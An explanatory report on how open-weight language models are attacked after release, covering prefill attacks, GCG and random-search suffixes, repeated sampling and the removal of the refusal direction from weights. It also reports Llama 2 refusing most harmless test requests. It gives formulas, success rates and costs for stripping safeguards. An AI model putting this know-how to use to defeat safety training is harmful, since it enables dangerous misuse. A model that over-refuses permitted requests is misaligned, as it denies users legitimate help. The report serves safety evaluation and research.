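# Attack techniques invented after an open-weight model is released

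## What can an attacker do with a frozen open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are examples. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer controls or supervises, and people use it through a website or a programming interface (API). Developers usually train both kinds to refuse dangerous requests, but academics and others keep finding ways around the refusals.

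When someone discovers a new attack, the developer of a hosted model can respond by changing the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change or recall the copies already on other people's machines. An attacker in 2026 can use a new attack on the same weights that the developer published in, say, 2023, and the developer's safety tests from 2023 are older than the attack. Whether such tests can cover later attacks, or only those already known, depends on what the attacker can access.

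### Weights, activations and refusals

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. For example, gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion of them in 36 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The file is 60.8 GiB, and the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB.

A language model uses its weights to assign probabilities. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request $x$ and the part of the answer written so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next:

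$$P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation.

Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes while making each prediction. For every token, gpt-oss-120b passes a list of 2,880 such numbers from layer to layer. Replacing "bake a cake" with "build a bomb" in a request changes the activations but not the weights.

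Safety training is training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they rated well, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, explain. Developers also write attacks of their own and train the model to resist them. The product is a refusal, such as "I can't help with that" in reply to a request for a nerve agent recipe. Safety training of this kind changes which answers are probable. It doesn't necessarily remove what the model knows, and that is why getting past a refusal is worth an attacker's trouble. (OpenAI also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the data that gpt-oss learned from. An attacker gains less from breaking a refusal if there is nothing behind it.)

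Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. The judge that decides which answers count as harmful may be a person, a crude word-matching rule or another language model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates are invalid because the studies differ in their judges, their requests or the number of tries they allow.

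The number of attempts alone can outweigh every other factor. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 115 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{115}$, or about 69%, so either figure can accurately describe the same model.

### What the holder of the weights controls

Anyone who can type to a model controls the user's prompt. Many jailbreaks need nothing else, including role-play scenarios and many-shot prompting, which fills a long prompt with examples of compliance. These attacks can work against both hosted and open-weight models. Someone who has the weights also controls five other things, each of which enables its own attacks.

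The system prompt is the standing instruction that comes before the conversation. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resolve conflicts by ranking the system message first, then the developer's message, then the user's. Whoever runs the model locally writes the system message, so an attacker can give harmful instructions from the highest rank or delete protective ones. The attacker also controls the hidden markers that separate speakers. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), a set of attacks on gpt-oss-20b, distinguishes ordinary end users, whose text always arrives inside the proper format, from stronger attackers, who can rearrange the format or forge the model's own reasoning. The gap between hosted and open models is narrower for the system prompt than for the other controls, since customers of a hosted API can often write one too, though they can't switch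 off the provider's filters.

Control of the response prefix means that the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. If the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens as $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k$, the model continues from

$$P(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k)$$

and has to carry on from an opening that it would probably never have chosen. Safety training often works by making a refusal likely right at the start of the answer. An opening that already agrees to help skips the point where the training was strongest. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 ways of doing this on 50 open-weight models, with five variants of each. Their main test set held 179 unambiguously harmful requests, and an answer counted as a success only if two separate judge models both rated it harmful enough.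 On six large recent models, the rate approached 100% for nearly all of them when any of the 115 attempts could count. The most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, still reached 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

Those figures depend on allowing many tries, but Struppek and colleagues also gave the models the same number of tries without any prefix. DeepSeek-R1 still produced harmful answers to 83% of requests, so much of the attack's success on that model came from repeated tries. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next mostly refused until the attacker wrote the opening of the response, which is much better evidence that the prefix matters.

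Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran known single-prompt jailbreaks against eight open-weight models and saw unsafe responses rise only from 11.08% to 18.65%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the results above, because the benchmark figure is an average over attacked responses, while the prefix figure counts a request as lost if even one of 115 attempts gets through. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this sort of comparison.

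The sampling method is the rule for picking a token from the probabilities. A local user can choose an unusual rule, make the choices more random, and draw as many answers as the hardware allows, then keep the most harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different levels of randomness. The average success rate of a single try hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts spread out considerably. That spread helps an attacker who can try repeatedly, because a prompt that works one time in ten will very likely work at least once in fifty tries.

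An attacker with access to a model's activations can change them while the model is running. *Activation Surgery* (2026) describes an attacker who runs the model on several inputs, records the activations, and substitutes some of them at chosen layers during a later answer. The attacker doesn't change the prompt or the weights and needs no training data. The best-known attack through activations erases the refusal direction, a direction in the activations whose removal largely stops the model from refusing.

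Finally, an attacker can change the weights themselves. They can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, on examples of compliance with harmful requests or on specialist harmful material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists other changes known to weaken safeguards, including pruning (deleting some weights), quantization (storing them less precisely) and merging with another model. Some companies sell fine-tuning of models they host, but they run the training themselves and can inspect the data.

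An experiment in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) gives an idea of how much attackers gain from access to a model's internals. The researchers took a Llama 3 model that scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and applied methods meant to suppress that knowledge. The method that scored best overall reduced accuracy to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised it only to 28%, so a tester who tried only prompts would have thought the knowledge was gone. The best of six tampering attacks, which altered activations or weights, raised it to 66%.

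### What the developer can do about it

A hosted model sits behind several layers that its developer can adjust at any time. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that a provider can withhold many of the controls above. From May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 returned an error to customers who changed the main sampling settings. Claude Fable 5, released in June, also returns an error if a customer writes the start of its response. Classifiers (separate programs that look for dangerous content) check requests to Fable 5 and its answers as it writes them, and Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days. In August, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, and requests to it through the company's API now fail. The notes don't present the limits on prefixes and sampling as security measures, so Anthropic may have had other reasons for them, but they still close those routes to attackers.

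The holder of an open-weight model can delete or bypass all of these layers. A developer may publish a good filter alongside the weights, and honest businesses may well use it, but nobody can make an attacker run it, and nobody sees the attacker's requests.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version was so flattering and agreeable that it raised mental health concerns. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it published that August and which people were downloading more than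 three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Taking down its own download page would not remove those copies, and OpenAI had acknowledged in the model card that it would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access after release.

The comparison is imperfect because the GPT-4o episode involved a product flaw and no attacker, and Casper and colleagues don't suggest that gpt-oss-120b needed recalling. But it does show that the same company, with the same staff and skills, could withdraw a flawed version of GPT-4o but could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b.

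Even a developer that hosts its model can't easily repair each weakness. OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o with an older version that weekend rather than fixing it. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that language models have no equivalent of a software patch. Light retraining against a particular weakness tends not to hold, and robust repair probably requires an expensive new training run. The hosted developer's advantage is therefore mostly that it can put safeguards around the model and replace the model when necessary. But Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

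After an open-weight model is released, hosting sites can remove it, which stops many casual users, and its developer can publish a better version. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that motivated people can still find copies, and that no developer can guarantee that users will adopt an update. Attackers in particular have good reason to keep the old version.

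### Three meanings of "new attack"

If old copies stay exposed, the kind of attack found later matters a great deal. Headlines and paper titles tend to call all these attacks "new", a word that covers three situations that reflect very differently on the people who tested the model.

It is useful here to classify attacks by mechanism, meaning how an attack gets its result, rather than by the wording of one prompt, so a new role-play script is not a new attack class. Maple and colleagues sort jailbreaks this way and keep the mechanism separate from the harm the attacker intends. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), another benchmark, treats published attacks as a source of mechanisms to rebuild in new forms, since the mechanism is what carries over to other models.

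An unknown mechanism is one that nobody had described when the model was released, so testers could not have looked it up and run it. At most, they could have left a margin for unforeseen attacks, for instance by testing with more access than any known attack required.

An untried mechanism is one that was already in the literature but that nobody had used on this particular model. For example, researchers had described prefix attacks by 2023, so the developers of models released in 2025 could have tested for the mechanism, even though Struppek and colleagues invented most of the 23 strategies they tested in 2026. A failure against an untried mechanism reflects a gap in coverage that more thorough testing would have closed.

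The remaining possibility is an improved attack, one that the tester knew about and that later became cheaper or stronger. *AI Security Leaderboard* leaves out attacks that search for a working prompt by repeatedly querying the target, because they cost much more, though it acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. That is reasonable, but its results hold only while the search stays expensive. The same goes for fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make the attack more expensive, and they estimate that even thousands of training steps may take minutes and tens of dollars. If the tester made a mistake in such cases, it was in the threat model, meaning the access, skill and budget that the test assumed the attacker would have.

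The sections below sort the evidence by these three cases, which takes some judgement because the result depends on how narrowly one defines a mechanism. For example, Che and colleagues were already disturbing activations in early 2025. *Activation Surgery* was therefore untried on a model released that summer if all changes to activations count as one mechanism, but it may have been unknown if transplanting states from one run to another counts as a separate one. The fairest way to settle such cases is probably to ask what a competent tester could have built from published work on the day of release.

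## What happened to Llama 2 after its release?

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, including chat versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights (7B, 13B and 70B) that it had trained to refuse harmful requests. Llama 2 is no longer a leading model, but researchers have been attacking the same files for more than three years, and few frozen models have such a long record. *SlotGCG* (June 2026) and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026) both still use the 7B and 13B chat models as targets.

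### What Meta tested

According to Meta's release paper, *Llama 2* (2023), more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried to make the models misbehave. They covered harms such as criminal planning and human trafficking, and attacks such as hypothetical questions, misspelled requests, long dialogues and prompts in other languages. Some of them checked whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The paper calls those findings marginal and says Meta mitigated them.

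Meta used the successful attacks for training and then tested again. Over several rounds, the number of prompts that drew a violating answer from the 7B model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. Each new version also refused, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds.

Meta tested the safety of its chat models and their competitors with about 2,000 adversarial prompts, of which 1,351 were single messages and 623 were longer conversations. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. The Llama 2 chat models did as well as or better than the competitors, including ChatGPT. Meta cautioned that the prompt set was limited and the ratings subjective.

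These are respectable results, but at 0.45 an hour, a patient person could still expect to find something in an afternoon. The larger problem is that the tests assumed chat access. Every attack style listed in the paper is something a person can type into a chat window, but Meta was about to release the weights. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on the release, noted that members of the public had quickly found problems in a model "that cannot be unreleased or fully patched".

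### The suffix attack

On July 27, 2023, days after Llama 2's release, Zou, Wang and colleagues published an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They had already shown preliminary results to Meta and three other companies.

GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a string of tokens after it, which usually looks like gibberish. A computer searches for a string that makes the model likely to open its answer by agreeing. This is the same weak point that prefix attacks exploit, except that here the attacker reaches it through the prompt. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k$ the agreeing opening, the search tries to make this quantity small:

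$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(\hat{y}_i \mid x, s, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{i-1})$$

A lower $L(s)$ means a more probable opening. Because tokens are discrete, an attacker can't change a word slightly to see whether that helps, and trying every possible replacement at every position would take far too long. GCG therefore computes a gradient, the same kind of calculation used in training, to estimate which replacements would lower $L(s)$ the most. It tests a random selection of the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so anyone with a copy of Llama 2 could do it, but ChatGPT's customers could not do it for ChatGPT.

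The attack succeeded against the 7B chat model on 56% of 100 requests when each request had its own suffix. Zou and colleagues also searched for one suffix that would work on 25 requests at once. It succeeded on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 other requests that were not used in the search. The 84% is the more worrying figure, because one person with the skill and hardware can run the search and anyone else can then paste the suffix into their own requests.

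Zou and colleagues say that each ingredient of GCG already existed in a very similar form and that combining them carefully made the attack reliable. Its closest predecessor, AutoPrompt, dates from 2020. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position in the suffix at each step and looks for a replacement there, while GCG considers all positions. When Zou and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 45% of requests with a separate suffix for each, and on 35% of new requests with a shared suffix. If Meta had got those results in June 2023, before the release, it would have had good reason to worry.

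But that tester might easily have picked the wrong method. Two other published search methods scored between 0% and 1% in the same experiments, and a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues had reported that automatic search did not produce reliable attacks on language models. The AutoPrompt figures also overstate what was possible with the methods known before release, since that run used some of the new paper's other design choices. GCG is best classed as an improved attack, because its mechanism had already been published, though earlier results suggested it was weak.

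### Asking the same question again

In October 2023, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang et al.) showed that an attacker can expose a model's weaknesses by changing the sampling method, without changing the request.

An October 2026 experiment shows how little an attacker needs to change. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave the 7B chat model 50 harmful requests in their original wording. When the model answered each request once, all three judges put the attack success rate at 0%. The researchers then drew 100 answers to each request, using the default randomness setting of a common program for running models, and counted a request as a successful attack if any of its answers was judged a success.

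The measured success rate depended heavily on the scoring method. It was 100% with a rule that looks for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model following detailed scoring instructions. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the true rate at about 42%. The lower figures are more believable, though they come from only 50 requests and the team did not repeat the experiment. Even so, the model refused every request at the first attempt but complied with roughly four or five in ten when asked enough times.

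Repeated sampling did not have to be discovered after Llama 2's release. A tester in July 2023 could have asked the model each question a hundred times, so the attack was at most untried. The hard part would have been deciding how many tries to allow, because someone who runs the model at home can leave it running all night.

### Random search

The most damaging prompt attack on Llama 2 came in April 2024. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) also searched for a suffix, but without gradients. They changed a few tokens at random, checked whether the model had become more likely to start its reply with an agreeing word, and kept the change if it had. This method requires only the model's token probabilities, which anyone with the weights can read.

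They combined the search with a hand-written template of rules, placed around the request to push the model towards agreeing. They also used the suffix found for an easy request as the starting point for harder ones, which they call self-transfer.

On the 7B chat model, the template alone succeeded on 0% of 50 requests. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and adding self-transfer raised it to 100%. The full attack also reached 100% on the 13B and 70B models, where the template alone had scored 0%. GPT-4 judged the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it received the top score. The researchers kept Meta's protective system prompt, which a real attacker would delete.

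Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may not help a criminal even if GPT-4 gives it a perfect score. But their other judges gave similar results in almost all cases, and they also looked through the answers themselves.

Andriushchenko and colleagues built their attack from techniques even older than GCG's. The random search algorithm they cite is from 1963, and all three researchers had used random search against image classifiers in 2020. Their attack was another improvement on earlier ones, and the main addition was that they adjusted it for each model. No single version worked well on all of them. They argue that testing with even a large collection of fixed attacks can seriously overestimate a model's robustness. The same would apply to any release test that uses a fixed list of attacks.

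(Prompts were not the only route. Researchers also removed Llama 2's refusals by fine-tuning in 2023 and by erasing the refusal direction in 2024, and later sections explain both. Many-shot prompting had less to work with, because Llama 2 can read only a fairly short prompt.)

### Why the figures don't form a curve

The table lists the main results by date. It includes results from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which studies human-like attacks and is discussed at the end of this section.

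| Date | Attack | Access needed | Result on the chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, 2023 | Hand-written prompts in Meta's own tests (*Llama 2*) | Prompts | 7B: 0.45 successful prompts per tester per hour, down from 1.8 |
| July 2023 | Suffix search with gradients (Zou and colleagues) | Weights | 7B: 56% with separate suffixes; 84% on new requests with a shared suffix |
| October 2023 | Changed sampling method (Huang and colleagues) | Sampling settings | Exposed weaknesses without a new prompt |
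| April 2024 | Template, random search and self-transfer (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 7B, 13B and 70B: 100% |
| 2025 | Human-like persuasion by other AI models (Panfilov and colleagues) | Prompts | All three sizes resisted better than their capability predicted |
| October 2026 | 100 answers to each unchanged request (Nguyen and colleagues) | Repeated prompts | 7B: 42% to 100% of requests, depending on the judge |

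The published success rates don't show how quickly a frozen model becomes easier to attack, because they were measured in different ways. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare their own 100% with earlier best results of 92% for the 7B model, 30% for the 13B and 38% for the 70B. They note that the 30% and 38% come from a different set of requests and a different judge, so the apparent gain on the two larger models is not a like-for-like comparison. The 92% came from an attack in which another AI model rewrites the request to be more persuasive. That figure took ten restarts, and with only one it was 46%. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a version of the same attack in 2026, it succeeded 26%, 0% and 22% of the time according to their three judges.

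Differences like these were normal at the time. *HarmBench*, a benchmark published in February 2024, lists nine earlier evaluations. One used 40 harmful requests and marked the answers by hand, while another used 390 and had a language model mark them. Automated marking methods also varied in accuracy. In the benchmark's own checks, a rule that mostly detects refusals agreed with human markers 70% of the time, compared with 93% for the benchmark's purpose-built classifier.

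GCG is a good example because so many people have run it on the same 7B weights. Zou and colleagues got a 56% success rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues quote 54% from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), but the version of that paper with a newer set of requests gives 2%. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran a shorter search, got 34%, 4% or 18%, depending on the judge. A reader could pick two of these numbers and make it seem that Llama 2 became much weaker or much stronger over time, although the weights never changed.

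*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the best like-for-like comparison. It tested four attacks on the 7B chat model with the same 100 requests and the same judge, Llama 3 70B. The judge had agreed with human experts on about 91% of a set of examples. The tests also turned off randomness in the model's answers, so no attack could benefit from lucky sampling.

A popular hand-written role-play template from March 2023, before Llama 2 existed, scored 0%. PAIR, an October 2023 attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, also scored 0%. GCG, from July 2023, scored 3%. The random search attack from April 2024 scored 90%.

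Since the model, requests and judge were all the same, this is strong evidence that the difference in scores came mostly from a better attack. GCG probably scored below its original 56% because the requests were harder and the judge was stricter, as Chao and colleagues suggest. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the attacks needed different access and different amounts of computing, and the inventors of the random search attack helped write the benchmark, while GCG ran on its default settings. The random search averaged only 25 queries per request, compared with 256,000 for GCG, but that leaves out the queries used to develop the template and find the first suffix.

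*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) later ranked the attacks differently. GCG succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2 with its full query budget, and another automated attack, DSN, reached 97%. An attack listed only as "Adaptive" reached just 2%, though it reached 100% on Llama 3. If that is the method of Andriushchenko and colleagues, as the name suggests, the 100% they reported depends on fitting the attack to the target model. Their own Llama 2 results also suggest this, since half of the successes on the 7B model came from self-transfer. In each comparison, at least one automated attack succeeded on 90% or more of the requests.

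### What the safety training achieved

Panfilov and colleagues found that Meta's safety training had some value. They used language models as attackers, with four methods that imitate human testers' tactics, such as persuasion, role play and gradual escalation over several messages. Across more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, they allowed up to 25 attempts at each harmful request and recorded the best result.

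More capable targets generally resisted better, and the researchers could predict success fairly well from the gap in capability between the attacking model and the target. Of the 29 targets, only the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3 broke this pattern. They were much harder to persuade than their scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning predicted. Later Llama models fit the same pattern as other developers' models.

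Other experiments found similar results. The role-play template that scored 0% on Llama 2 in JailbreakBench succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna, another open-weight model of the period. Nguyen and colleagues put twenty examples of harmful compliance before each request and also got a 0% success rate on Llama 2 with every judge. The main contrary result, the 92% success rate for persuasive rewriting, has not held up well in later tests.

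Panfilov and colleagues don't know the cause, but they think the 8B Llama 3 had probably been trained against attacks, while Llama 2 simply tended to refuse too much. There is good evidence that Llama 2 did. Chao and colleagues wrote 100 harmless requests on the same subjects as their harmful ones, such as asking how businesses have illegally used charitable donations. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them, while Vicuna refused 9%. Meta had reported a false refusal rate of about 0.05% on ordinary requests, but a much higher rate on 210 harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Some of Llama 2's resistance to attacks therefore came from a general tendency to refuse, which makes a model safer but more annoying to use.

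The training still delayed people who attack by writing persuasive prompts. This protection was less useful for Llama 2 than it would be for a hosted model, where most attackers can do little besides write prompts. Anyone who failed to persuade Llama 2 could search for an attack suffix instead, and the first good search method appeared within days of the release. Attackers didn't all have to run the search themselves, because someone who has no idea how a suffix was found can still copy and paste one that works on most new requests.

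## How does removing the refusal direction work?

The prompt attacks on Llama 2 leave the model unchanged, so the attacker has to do something extra for every request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-time edit, now called abliteration, that makes a model answer most plainly worded harmful requests. The researchers tested it on 13 already published chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Three were the Llama 2 chat models, which were eleven months old when the paper appeared in June 2024.

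### Finding the direction

The attack targets the residual stream, the list of numbers (activations) that a model passes from layer to layer for each token. Each layer reads the list and adds its results to it. A list of two numbers marks a point on a flat map, and a longer list marks a point in a space with more dimensions, so there is a direction from one list to another.

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They recorded the residual stream at the end of each prompt, just before the model begins its answer. If $\mu$ is the average over the harmful instructions and $\nu$ the average over the harmless ones, the difference is

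$$r = \mu - \nu$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to a single request, such as whether it is about bombs or fraud, and keeps what the harmful requests have in common. Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat{r}$, which has the same direction and a length of 1.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with an average of (7, 9) for harmful requests and (4, 5) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (3, 4). Its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8).

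A real model has a separate difference for every layer and for several token positions. The researchers tested these candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when erased and best caused them when added, as long as it changed little else.

### Erasing it

To erase the direction from a residual stream $x$, the attacker measures how much of $x$ lies along $\hat{r}$ and subtracts that part:

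$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

The term $\hat{r}^\top x$ is a single number, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For $x = (5, 0)$ it is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 3$. The part to subtract is therefore $3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4)$, which leaves $x' = (3.2, -2.4)$. The same calculation for $x'$ gives $0.6 \times 3.2 + 0.8 \times (-2.4) = 1.92 - 1.92 = 0$, so nothing is left along $\hat{r}$.

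Erasing one direction removes half of a two-dimensional space, but gpt-oss-120b uses 2,880 numbers per token, so erasing one direction leaves 2,879 others unchanged. This helps explain how a model can stop refusing requests and still do arithmetic.

The attacker can make this subtraction at every layer and every token while the model runs, or build it into the weights. Each part of the model that adds to the residual stream does so through a table of weights $W$, and the edit replaces it with

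$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$$

The new weights add (3.2, −2.4) to the residual stream instead of (5, 0). The residual stream is a sum of such additions, so if none of them has a component along $\hat{r}$, the sum has none either.

Removing the refusal direction from a model's activations has the same effect as removing it from the weights, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats the two as different threat models. Changing activations requires special software every time the model runs, while editing the weights produces an ordinary model file that people can copy and use without knowing how it was made.

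### Results on the 13 models

The models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench before the edit. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals and made unsafe answers common. Arditi and colleagues scored the answers by checking for refusal phrases and by using a Meta model to classify the text as safe or unsafe.

Adding the direction to the activations, instead of removing it, made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals, because adding a mere by-product of refusing would not produce them.

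The same direction may explain why suffix attacks work. In Qwen 1.8B, a harmful request normally produced a strong signal along the refusal direction. Adding a random suffix barely changed the signal, but adding an attack suffix reduced it to nearly the level of a harmless request. The researchers examined only one attack suffix on one model, so the explanation may not apply to others.

To compare the weight edit with other attacks, the researchers tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench. Under HarmBench's rules, each model should keep its default system prompt, so they ran the test with that prompt and then again without it.

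| Model | Attack success rate with the default system prompt | Without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety instructions, while Qwen's is minimal. Arditi and colleagues concluded that this difference in wording probably didn't explain all of the gap. The two model families may respond differently to system prompts.

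Keeping the system prompt makes sense when testing a hosted model, whose provider writes the prompt, but not when testing Llama 2, because an attacker can delete it. A tester who followed the benchmark's rules would have reported that the weight edit almost never worked on the 70B model, even though an attacker who left out the prompt would have succeeded on nearly two requests in three. The tester's ranking of the attacks would also have been misleading, because the gradient-based suffix search beat the weight edit on all three Llama 2 models when the prompt was in place.

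### What it takes to run the attack

Fine-tuning had already removed refusals from open-weight models in 2023, but it requires examples of harmful answers, which someone has to write or find, and gradient-based training, which takes more computing than running the model. Ablation requires neither, because the attacker supplies only a few hundred requests, without answers, and the computer runs the model on them and does some subtraction.

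Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing the refusal direction from a 70B model takes less than $5 of computing. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) cites a 2023 attack that fine-tuned a model of that size for just under $200. A serious criminal could easily afford either sum, and Arditi and colleagues thought their method only slightly lowered the bar. The reduction in the skill and data required was probably more important than the savings.

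The low cost helps testers as much as attackers. A company can run an ablation test without assembling the collection of bomb recipes it might use in a fine-tuning test. Before June 2024, it would have had to invent the full method itself, although one of the paper's authors had proposed in 2023 to look for a refusal direction. For Llama 2, ablation is therefore the closest example so far of an attack whose mechanism was unknown at release. For a model released in 2025 or 2026, the mechanism is already known, though it may not have been tried on that model.

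### One direction or several?

The paper's title claims more than the attack requires. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and acknowledged that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Later work gives that caveat some support. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reviews evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Young also cites an experiment by Petrov in which the harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones. The subtraction then produced no working direction, so the usual method may depend partly on differences in subject matter.

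*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for more than one direction by searching for them with gradients. The search produced what the paper calls concept cones. A cone consists of every direction that one can make by mixing a few basic ones, $b_1$ to $b_N$, in non-negative amounts:

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The basic directions are at right angles to each other. The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and measured how well erasing each direction worked as an attack. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. If this finding is right, Arditi and colleagues found one of many directions that would have worked.

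*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If refusal had a single direction, the values should have been close to 1. They were typically 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and several pairs were almost at right angles.

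But when the researchers pushed a model along any of those directions, they got nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused. Erasing a direction gave a less clear-cut result, because other components of refusal remained. The researchers suggest that the model has a shared core of refusal features, plus others specific to each category.

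An attacker mostly cares whether erasing more directions removes more refusals. Shi and colleagues point out that the existence of several directions doesn't mean it will, and the evidence is mixed. Young reports that Piras and colleagues got better results by erasing several directions than by erasing one. Shi and colleagues erased one direction from a large 2026 model, and some refusals survived, mainly of requests involving violence, sexual content or hate. They then fitted subspaces (sets of directions to erase together) of 1 to 12 dimensions to those categories, but some refusals survived every time.

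The single-direction account is probably too simple a description of what happens inside a model. It has worked better as a guide to attacking one, since erasing a single well-chosen direction often removes most refusals. A model in which refusal has five dimensions may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who erases only one.

### Newer and larger models

Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for larger or later models. Many of those models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Shi and colleagues tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of this kind with 320 billion weights. Each of its expert layers has 288 experts and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always active. It also has four parallel residual streams instead of one.

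The edit worked only when the researchers applied it almost everywhere in the model. Editing the attention weights alone, which move information between tokens, lowered their refusal score by 0.039. Editing the ordinary dense layers alone lowered it by 0.016, and editing the experts alone lowered it by 0.148. Those effects add up to about 0.2, but editing all three groups together lowered the score by 0.776. A plausible reason is that any unedited group still writes enough of the direction for later layers to use.

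The usual ablation recipe was designed for older models, and it skips most of the experts without raising an error. On GLM-5.3-Flash, it lowered refusal by only 0.066. A tester who saw that result could easily have concluded that the model resisted ablation, when the recipe had missed most of the relevant weights.

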